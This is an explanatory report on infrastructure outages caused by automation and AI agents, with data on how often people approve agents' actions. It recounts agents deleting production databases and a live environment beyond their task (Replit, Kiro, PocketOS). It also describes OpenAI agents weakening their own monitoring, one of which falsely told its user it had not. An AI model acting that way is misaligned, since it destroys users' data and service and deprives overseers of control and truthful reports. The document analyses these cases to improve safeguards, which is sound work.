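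AWS describes the nearly two hours of attempts before 4:14 AM in one phrase, "after attempting multiple mitigation steps". A team training people or agents for such an overload would want to know what the engineers tried, why it failed and how they found the remedy. In *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems*, a Google podcast episode, Nash, a co-founder of the incident-research project The VOID, complains about similar gaps. She had heard a conference speaker describe how engineers "stumbled upon" solutions to a difficult failure. When she asked for details, the answer was essentially that some very capable people had worked it out.

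### Could an approval gate have prevented it?

Any answer involves imagining an event that did not happen, and hindsight makes the warning signs seem clearer than they were. But AWS describes the mechanism in enough detail to consider what a reviewer would have seen at each step.

Requiring human approval for every DNS plan would probably not have helped. Plan 100 was correct when the Planner wrote it, so a reviewer would have approved both it and plan 140. Plan 100 became harmful only because an Enactor applied it late. Waiting for approval could even make this kind of failure more likely, because a plan would have more time to go out of date between the check and the update. Making approvals expire quickly would reduce the danger, but so would having software repeat the check at the moment of the update, which would not take up anyone's time.

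If the deletion had required human approval, a reviewer would have seen a request to remove a plan that was many versions out of date. Such requests are normally correct, and a reviewer who had approved hundreds of them would have had little reason to refuse this one. The request would have looked dangerous only if it had also shown that the plan was in use, and software that could detect this could refuse to delete the plan without a reviewer.

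Requiring human approval makes more sense for failover. An engineer who knew that new machines lacked their network settings might have realised that the health checks were wrong. But if a group of data centres really fails at three in the morning, customers stay connected to broken equipment until someone approves the failover.

| Automatic step | What a reviewer would probably have seen | A rule that software could enforce |
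|---|---|---|
| Apply the delayed plan | A valid plan | Check again that it is the newest plan just before each update |
| Delete the old plan | A plan many versions out of date | Never delete a plan that is in use |
| Move traffic away from a group of data centres | Many failed health checks | Remove only a limited amount of capacity |

AWS's remedies were also mostly technical limits. It disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans. It planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. It also planned to test the recovery of the lease software and to slow incoming work when queues grow long.

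A limit on failover guards against false alarms but can keep broken servers in service. Suppose the online shop needs thirty of its forty payment servers to carry its traffic, and fourteen servers share one group of data centres. If faulty health checks cause the removal of all fourteen, the remaining 26 are overloaded. A limit of ten removals keeps thirty in service. But if all fourteen have really failed, the same limit leaves four broken servers among the thirty, and about 13 percent of requests fail until someone removes them. The shop could let software remove the first ten without approval and page an engineer about the rest. Engineers would then need to approve only the large failovers, where a false alarm does the most harm.

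### Google's maintenance software stops the network controllers

AWS's failure began with routine updates that have to happen quickly. Planned maintenance can usually wait, so delaying it for review does less harm. On 2 June 2019, software that automates maintenance in Google's data centres caused an outage of up to four hours and 25 minutes. The outage affected Google Cloud customers in several regions, as well as YouTube and Google's office software.

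Google Cloud (2019) attributes the outage to two incorrect but normally harmless settings and a software bug. The programs that control Google's network run as jobs on clusters of servers. One setting caused the maintenance software to stop these jobs during maintenance, and the other made their clusters eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug allowed the software to stop several clusters at once, even in different physical locations.

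At 11:45 AM, maintenance began at one location. The software listed the jobs to stop there, but the list included clusters that also ran network control jobs elsewhere, and the software stopped them all. A safeguard called "fail static" kept the network operating with its last known settings for several minutes after the controllers stopped. Then the routes between some locations disappeared, and the remaining links became congested.

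Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools competed for bandwidth on the same congested network. Some engineers had to travel to secure facilities to use backup methods. By 1:01 PM they had found the cause and halted the maintenance software.

Stopping the faulty automation did not restore the network. Several locations had lost their configuration data when all their controllers stopped, so engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it. They began installing the new configuration at 2:03 PM, and full service returned at 4:10 PM. More than two thirds of the outage came after engineers had stopped the automation. Some of Google's systems for private network connections had also entered a protective state during the disruption, and people had to take them out of it.

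An approval gate makes more economic sense here than for AWS's address updates. Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $50, an outage of this kind costs $50 million, and delaying planned maintenance costs nothing. The reviews would break even if they prevented one such outage per million maintenance events.

Whether a reviewer would have noticed the problem depends on what the request contained. A request to "begin maintenance at one location" would have looked routine, but a list showing that the software was about to stop network controllers at several locations might have alarmed an experienced engineer. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study also did better with more information, though they were not reviewing data-centre maintenance.

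Google chose a stricter safeguard, planning to make its cluster software reject requests to stop jobs at several locations at once, "regardless of origin". A hurried engineer could not override such a rule by clicking "approve". Google also planned two changes that would not prevent mistakes but would give people more time to correct them. It would let the network run longer without its controllers, and it would store the network configuration so that it would survive a similar failure, which Google expected to make recovery about ten times faster.

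### Facebook's audit tool lets a harmful command through

Software safeguards can fail. Facebook had a tool that checked maintenance commands for mistakes, but on 4 October 2021 it failed to stop a command that disconnected all of the company's data centres. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a conference talk by a Meta engineer (Richard, 2022).

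Facebook (2021) explains that the command was supposed to assess the available capacity of its backbone, the fibre network that connects its data centres. Instead, it took down every connection in the backbone. A bug kept the audit tool from blocking the command.

A second automatic safeguard then made the failure worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which the rest of the internet uses to find its services, are in smaller facilities around the world. If a facility cannot reach the data centres, its connection is probably faulty, so its DNS servers stop advertising their location and users are sent to a healthy facility. With the whole backbone down, the DNS servers in every facility stopped advertising at once, and nobody could find Facebook's servers even though the DNS servers still worked. AWS's failover similarly responded to a widespread problem as though the equipment in one place had failed.

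The same failure took down the engineers' normal and backup network connections, along with many internal diagnostic tools that needed DNS. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them down. Facebook considered slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better day-to-day security because it hoped such outages would be rare.

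After reconnecting the backbone, engineers brought services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook runs "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, data centre or region offline. It says these drills gave engineers the experience to manage the gradual restart, although it had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

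Facebook does not identify who or what issued the command, so it is hard to say whether human approval would have prevented the outage. If an engineer typed it, a person had already decided to run it, believing that it would only measure capacity. A second engineer might have believed the same, especially if the audit tool showed no problem. Communications of the ACM notes that the exact command, the tool and the bug remain unclear. When asked about the tool, a company spokesperson had nothing to add to the published account. Other companies therefore cannot check whether their own tools have the same bug.

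### A smaller failure at Meta

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Meta, formerly Facebook, describes an incident that ended better. A new version of a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to servers, began stopping jobs that should have kept running. One of those jobs stored data that the scheduler itself needed, so the scheduler stopped too. Engineers could not reverse the change in the usual way because that required a working scheduler.

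Meta introduces all changes in stages, so the faulty version had reached only one data centre. Engineers redirected users to other data centres, and most users had only a short outage. The team then used emergency tools that can start programs without a scheduler. They ran a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code switched off, waited for the jobs to restart, and reversed the original change.

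Lopreiato and colleagues emphasize that automatic tests of the emergency tools are not enough. Major outages are so rare that engineers seldom use these tools, so they may not use them confidently or correctly under stress. Meta therefore requires regular team drills. Bainbridge described the same problem of skills fading without use and suggested a similar remedy.

The staged rollout probably did more than an approval gate could have. It only had to keep the fault in one place long enough for people to see it, whereas a reviewer would have had to find an unknown bug and an unexpected dependency before the release. A staged rollout would not have protected against Google's maintenance bug, which affected several locations from a single starting point, so a company also has to test whether its boundaries contain a failure.

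### How often do people have to step in?

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often people have to repair it. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) tried to answer that question in its 2024 report on automation in software, using more than 10,000 public incident reports. Nash presented the report at an engineering conference.

Researchers searched the database for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "retry storm" and "self-healing". The search produced 459 candidate reports, which they narrowed to 189. They then labelled the roles that automation played in each incident:

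- It helped detect the problem.
- It contributed to the problem.
- It made the repair harder.
- It formed part of the solution.
- People had to intervene manually.
- The company planned changes to automation afterwards.

One incident could have several labels. In Google's 2019 outage, for example, automation helped cause the failure, lost configuration data made the repair harder, and Google planned changes to the automation afterwards. Nash reports that people had to intervene in 75 percent of the incidents involving automation. The VOID (2024) adds that these situations are usually more complex and harder to diagnose than the ones the automation was designed for. It lists several ways automation made incidents worse, including repeated requests that overloaded services, unexpected interactions between components, and lost access to logs.

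The 75 percent figure overstates how often incidents need human intervention, because companies have more reason to publish reports about the failures that automation doesn't fix. A company has little reason to report that software restarted a crashed server without any customer noticing. It has a much stronger reason to publish a report if the restart fails and engineers spend six hours repairing the damage. Because of this selection effect, the figure does not show that automation fails three quarters of the time.

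An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose automation responds to 10,000 faults in a year. It repairs 9,900 by itself, and one in 300 of these, or 33, leads to a public report. People repair the other 100, all of which lead to public reports. People then intervened in about 75 percent of the 133 reported faults, but in only 1 percent of all faults.

The search terms may have added to the effect. They included "alerting" and "alerted", and automatic alerts are often meant to call a person. If an alert worked correctly and an engineer then fixed the fault, the incident would count as one where automation played a role and a person intervened. Narrowing the list to 189 reports may have removed some of these cases.

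The study still supports the narrower conclusion that people were usually necessary in failures that involved automation and were serious enough for a public report. A company that removes its engineers because automation handles the easy faults will therefore probably need them in its worst outages. The VOID concludes more broadly that companies should rethink automation and design it to work with people. That may be good advice, but these reports cannot show whether less automation would have led to fewer outages, because they don't include the mistakes people would have made instead.

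The same problem affects the AWS case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automation had applied one DNS plan a minute for five years before the outage. It would have made about 2.6 million updates with one disastrous failure. Engineers who made a mistake in one of every 10,000 updates would have made about 260 mistakes over the same number of updates, though most might have done much less damage. Comparing the two requires both the number of failures and the damage they caused.

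A company can avoid much of the selection effect in its own records by logging every automatic repair, successful or not, and noting when a person took over. Google's study of Autopilot came closer to this by also counting days without memory failures. Public accounts of near misses help too, such as Meta's account of its scheduler and The VOID's podcast episode *A Tale of A Near Miss*. But companies choose which near misses to describe, and they may prefer those in which their safeguards worked.

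### Two outages in November 2026

Two large outages on consecutive days in November 2026 also began with ordinary changes. On 12 November, Microsoft's Exchange Online email service failed for nearly a day. According to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026), 450 million users could not access their inboxes.

Microsoft first blamed two bugs in its network software. Eight days after the outage, its *Post Incident Report* (2026) gave a fuller explanation. A hidden defect in a special configuration of Windows made servers stop responding under heavy load. Three conditions combined to expose it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, so a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to refuse the maintenance or the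 traffic shift.

Automatic failover also made this outage worse. As servers failed, software redirected their traffic to working servers. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, which uses data from the network-monitoring company Kentik, reports that this overloaded them and that users' repeated attempts to connect complicated the recovery.

On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide from the afternoon until 8:15 PM Eastern time, after its network became unstable at 17 of its 22 centres for controlling long-distance flights. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, attributed the problem to two incompatible types of router. L3Harris said that replacing a copper circuit with fibre made the problem worse, until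 the network had more messages than it could handle. The FAA's backup communications were not independent, because they used the same network.

Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that neither outage has been linked to AI and that existing safeguards failed to detect or contain the effects of a routine change. The FAA had expanded an AI planning system nationwide three days before the failure, but officials did not connect the two. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause.

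The recent outages may be indirectly connected to AI. AI models have recently found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and companies have to install more patches to fix them. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the outages to patching on a much larger scale than before. The causes that Microsoft and L3Harris have named so far give this explanation little support.

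## Outages and data loss involving AI agents

AI agents were involved in several smaller failures between July 2025 and October 2026. The evidence for these is weaker than the post-incident reports from AWS, Google and Facebook. It comes mostly from customers' posts, short company statements and anonymous employees, and several of these sources had reasons to blame someone else.

### Replit's agent deletes a database during a code freeze

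In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days working with the agent on a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code, and later found that the agent had erased the database.

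The agent could reach the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate it from the development copy. The only checks on the agent were Lemkin's instructions, which no software enforced. Besides ordering the freeze, he had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reports.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data manually, although *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data loss could have become permanent.

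Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. Masad indicated that the freeze command would work in future, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

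In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon and the Financial Times agree on these facts but disagree about the cause.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* describes a newspaper report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, the AWS tool, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Nobody has published the original task. A senior AWS employee said that in this incident and a second one, engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

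Deleting and recreating an environment is a routine repair on a test system, where software can rebuild everything from stored instructions and no customers are affected. On a live system, the same repair leaves customers without service until the rebuild finishes.

According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". If both accounts are right, Kiro would have inherited those broader permissions. Google gives agents separate identities to prevent this.

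Two approval steps could have prevented the deletion. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but the newspaper reported that the engineers did not need that approval in this case. Kiro also asks its user for authorisation before acting, unless the user has configured it differently. Neither side has said whether the engineer reviewed the deletion and mistakenly approved it, or had told Kiro not to ask, in which case nobody reviewed it.

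In a February 2026 rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The rebuttal describes the interruption as brief but does not state its duration or whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

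Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times had linked that event to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. An Amazon spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of the company.

Afterwards AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder finds these late additions hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the cause was simply user error. But peer review can catch both engineers' and agents' mistakes, so requiring it is consistent with either cause.

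How much the rule helps depends on what the reviewer sees. Someone who approves an engineer's access for the afternoon will not see a deletion that an agent proposes an hour later. Review also takes staff time, and the newsletter Last Week in AWS points out that Amazon has been laying off the people it needs for this work.

### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

A second dispute followed within weeks. In early March, an outage of about six hours stopped some shoppers on Amazon's website and app from checking out, viewing prices or opening their accounts. More than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

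The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC also saw the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

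Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. Amazon added that the Financial Times had corrected "some of its initial assertions", but did not say which ones.

The two versions conflict less than they appear to. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change even if a person wrote all the code. The two versions also cover different periods. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the pattern in the briefing note went back to the third quarter, while Amazon's rebuttal describes outages over one week. There could have been several AI-assisted incidents over those months and only one that week.

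The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about what changed. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement and said it had updated its internal guidance. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. That phrase could describe slower rollouts or extra automatic checks, which wouldn't require anyone's approval.

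In the incident Amazon describes, the AI tool only gave advice, as at L1 on Google's scale. The engineer was responsible for deciding whether to follow it and accepted wrong advice, an error of commission. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. Both problems contributed, by Amazon's own account. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the old wiki page directly, but would have had a better chance of noticing its date.

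### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production database. The founder described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), and Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The two accounts agree on which command the agent ran and that excessive access allowed it.

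Crane was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in the staging copy of the system. According to Crane, it then went wrong as follows:

1. The agent found that two credentials did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
2. It searched for an API token, a code that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
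3. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also allowed the deletion of production data.
4. The agent sent one command. Railway's software checked that the token was valid and immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database.

The agent deleted the storage volume in nine seconds. A written rule prohibited it from running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording did not strictly cover a storage volume, though its purpose did. Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop actions that would destroy production systems, but they did not stop this deletion. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running each command.

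Railway had a better safeguard, but it applied only to volumes deleted through the company's web dashboard, whose data Railway kept for 48 hours before erasing it. The command used the API, the interface for programs, where deletions took effect immediately. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explained this difference to another customer, who wanted to recover data from before the evening of 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

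When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Replit's agent had also written that it "panicked". These statements are poor evidence of why either agent acted, because a language model writes such an explanation after the event, in answer to a question that implies a mistake. A log of the agent's commands is more reliable, though it records only what the agent did.

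Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not be limited by operation or environment, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it allowed everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single workspace, project, or environment within a project. But Abdelwahab concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest route gave more access than the job required.

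Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the backups. Crane believed they had disappeared with the volume, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. On Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

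Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But for more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A company that doesn't know whether its backup works has to start rebuilding by hand, even if the backup turns out to work.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) confirms that the company now waits 48 hours before completing any deletion through the API. Railway also delays deleting the backups, and it promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Crane wants further changes, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

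### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents had weakened the software that monitors them for misbehaviour. Both happened during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe incidents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Neither report mentions an outage or lost data.

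ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two agents that had enough access to change parts of their monitoring as they worked. Both considered whether the monitoring should stay in place, then treated routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One relied on an instruction about an earlier, different part of the work. The other falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring alone.

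OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly without intending harm, but said it had no "satisfying explanation". The company is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable and is developing tests for this tendency.

The incidents show a weakness in keeping a human on the loop when agents manage infrastructure. An engineer can stop a bad action only if the monitoring shows it, so an agent that can change the monitoring can remove the engineer from the loop, even if nobody decided that it should. The online shop could run its monitoring under an account the agent cannot use, and have software pause the agent and page an engineer whenever activity records stop arriving. It should not rely on the agent to report whether the monitoring still works.

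### Judgement, permissions or review?

The table classifies what went wrong in each case. The entry on Kiro's judgement is based on the Financial Times' sources, and the entry on PocketOS's agent is based on Crane's account.

| Case | Judgement | Permissions | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleted data during a freeze | Could reach the live database | Relied on instructions to the agent |
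| Cost Explorer | Chose to delete a live environment | Engineer's role was too broad | No second approval required |
| Amazon retail | Gave advice from an outdated page | Systems let one error spread | An engineer accepted the advice |
| PocketOS | Deleted storage to fix a credential problem | Token covered the whole account | No confirmation step in the API |
| OpenAI | Took routine instructions as permission | Could change the monitoring | The agents weakened the monitoring |

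If these accounts are right, every incident began with an agent's poor judgement. Excessive permissions, or systems that failed to limit the effects of an error, then let a bad choice cause a deletion, an outage or a loss of monitoring. Stronger models may make better choices, but a company can correct permissions today without knowing why the agent chose badly.

These cases provide less evidence about human review than the headlines suggest, because the retail incident is the only one where it is clear that a person considered the harmful step before it happened. In the others, people relied on safeguards that software did not enforce or that applied only to some ways of carrying out an action. Lemkin had asked to see every change, and Railway had a 48-hour delay, but neither protection covered the command that did the damage.

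A reviewer might not have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, without the word "production", so an engineer who knew that the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. Seeing the exact command was often not enough for the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment either. A request worded "this deletes the live customer database and its backups" would have been much easier to refuse.

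The delay that Railway added can work even if nobody understands the command in advance. Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have left ample time to reverse it. The rental companies would still have lost service until then, and the delay would not help if nobody noticed the missing data for a week. To recover data after the window closes, the company needs a separate backup that the agent cannot reach.

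Narrow permissions can also block a correct repair, as in Takayama's test of AWS's agent. But none of the tasks in these accounts seems to have required the access that allowed the harm. PocketOS's agent did not need to delete production storage to do a routine job in staging, and OpenAI's agents did not need to change their monitoring to write code.

### Could any tool have done the same?

Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could use a misconfigured role to delete an environment. Railway's software treated the agent's command exactly as it would have treated a script's. The outages at Google and Facebook also show that conventional automation can do much more damage than any of these agents did.

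The argument explains why the harm was possible, but not how likely it was. The expected number of harmful deletions is the number of tasks, multiplied by the chance that a person or program attempts a harmful deletion during a task, multiplied by the chance that the system allows it. A misconfigured role raises the last factor for people and agents alike. Agents may also increase the number of tasks and the chance of an attempt.

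Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's engineers perform 1,000 tasks a month using a role whose permissions are too broad, and mistakenly delete something important in one task out of 100,000. The company can expect such an accident about once in eight years. If agents make it possible to perform 10,000 tasks a month with the same role and are as careful as the engineers, it can expect one about every ten months. If the agents are also ten times as likely to make the mistake, it can expect one every month, even though the role's permissions have not changed.

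The PocketOS case suggests that agents can also make different mistakes from scripts and engineers. A script that manages web domains will not search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete storage. An engineer could do that, but would probably wonder why fixing a credential problem in staging required it. Abdelwahab similarly argues that people usually know why they are running a command, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift.

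Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it provided no data that outsiders could check (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). A useful comparison would report how many of every thousand changes are harmful, for agents and for people doing similar tasks with the same permissions. It would also report the total number of changes, because even if the rate of harmful changes stays the same, there will be more outages if agents make ten times as many changes.

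If any tool can cause the damage, the safeguard should apply to every tool. Google planned such a rule after its 2019 outage. Amazon's mandatory peer review also fits its argument, as long as the agent cannot bypass the review by using an engineer's existing access. Who should be held responsible for the damage is a separate, partly legal question.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Nobody has published a count of failures or attempts for AI agents working on live infrastructure, so their failure rate is unknown. Public cases alone can't establish it because companies may not disclose every failure. Suppose, for illustration, that agents carried out 10 million such tasks during the period and five failures became public. If those were the only failures, the rate would be one in two million. If companies had kept another 495 quiet, it would be one in 20,000.

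The reported incidents are also not a random sample. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses, and employees talked to a newspaper about Amazon. As with conventional outages, companies have less reason to report failures they fixed quickly. They can also record an incident as "user error" even though an agent carried out the action, which would keep it out of a count of AI failures.

Public databases do not solve the problem, because they draw largely on the same stories. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Kiro case, *Incident 1442* (2026), links to five reports, including Amazon's rebuttal. Its description attributes the competing claims to their sources, but an automatic classification names AI as the main cause. Amazon disputes this, so a tally of these labels would reflect only one side of the dispute.

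The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that includes the entry *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary states as fact that inadequate review of AI-generated code caused outages in both Amazon's shop and AWS. Amazon denies both that AI-written code caused the retail outages and that AWS was involved in them.

In the InfraBench benchmark, Gao and colleagues could count both the destructive commands and the total, but only on test systems. Amazon, Railway and Replit could better estimate the rate on real systems by counting how many deletions agents request, how many of those someone later reverses, and how many the owner never wanted.

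## Surveys and usage records: what operators permit

Companies rarely publish how often agents cause harm, but several have published how much people allow software to do. The Uptime Institute asks data-centre operators what they would allow AI to do, and their answers sound cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI record what users of their coding agents actually allow, and those users approve nearly everything.

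### What data-centre operators would allow

*Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an online survey from April and May 2026. The Uptime Institute asked owners and operators for which tasks, if any, they would allow AI to make operational decisions, assuming it had been adequately trained on historical data. Respondents could choose several tasks.

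| Task | 2025 (630 respondents) | 2026 (613 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Configuration changes | 14% | 16% |
| None | 6% | 9% |

Respondents were much more willing to let AI analyse data than act on it. They were also more willing to let it adjust setpoints (targets that equipment tries to maintain, such as a water temperature) within fixed ranges than to let it reconfigure mechanical and electrical equipment. Even so, fewer than a third would allow the kind of control that Google's cooling software has had since 2018.

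The table doesn't show a clear loss of trust since 2025. Even with random samples, differences of up to about five points could be due to chance for most of these tasks. Answers to another question changed more, with the share who expected AI to lower the risk of human error falling from 51 to 40 percent. Reducing operator error was one of IBM's main arguments for autonomic computing. Donnellan and colleagues think repeated reports of mistakes by AI systems in businesses probably explain the growing caution. Distrust of sensors is a less likely reason, because on average more than 90 percent of respondents were very or mostly confident in their operational data.

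The question did not specify the type of AI, so one respondent may have imagined a cooling controller and another a chatbot. Few organisations have experience with AI designed for data centres, and Donnellan and colleagues expect the answers to change as more gain it.

Respondents also had no way to say they would allow a task with human approval. An operator who would let AI propose a configuration change for an engineer to review might reasonably have left that box unchecked. The 16 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many would accept L2 on Google's scale, where software carries out a plan after a person approves it. The percentages are also shares of respondents rather than servers, so a few very large companies could automate much more of the world's computing capacity than these figures suggest.

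### How often users approve an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. By August they accepted 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

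Many users also avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, often one that lets any Python script run. Such a rule permits more than it may appear to, since a Python script can delete a database.

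One reason is that approvals take time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Some people also supervise several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, managed at least three agents at once at some point each week.

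Codex normally runs in a sandbox and asks for approval before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that these restrictions frustrate users, some of whom respond by switching to a "Full Access" mode that enforces no rules. Too many approval requests can therefore lead people to turn approval off entirely, which also removes its protection against dangerous actions.

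### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users who had completed 750.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary (on the loop).

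That is plausible, but the averages do not show that people watch the sessions they run with approval turned off, since the interruptions could come mostly from other sessions. Experience also may not explain the whole difference. The comparison covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

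Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The published list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action, although Claude classified the reasons and may have counted some such cases as corrections. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight. An interruption rate does not measure whether the overseer would notice a harmful command.

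The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only when the agent recognises its uncertainty, and PocketOS's agent deleted the production database without stopping to ask.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of actions, or about 8,000 in this sample, appeared irreversible.

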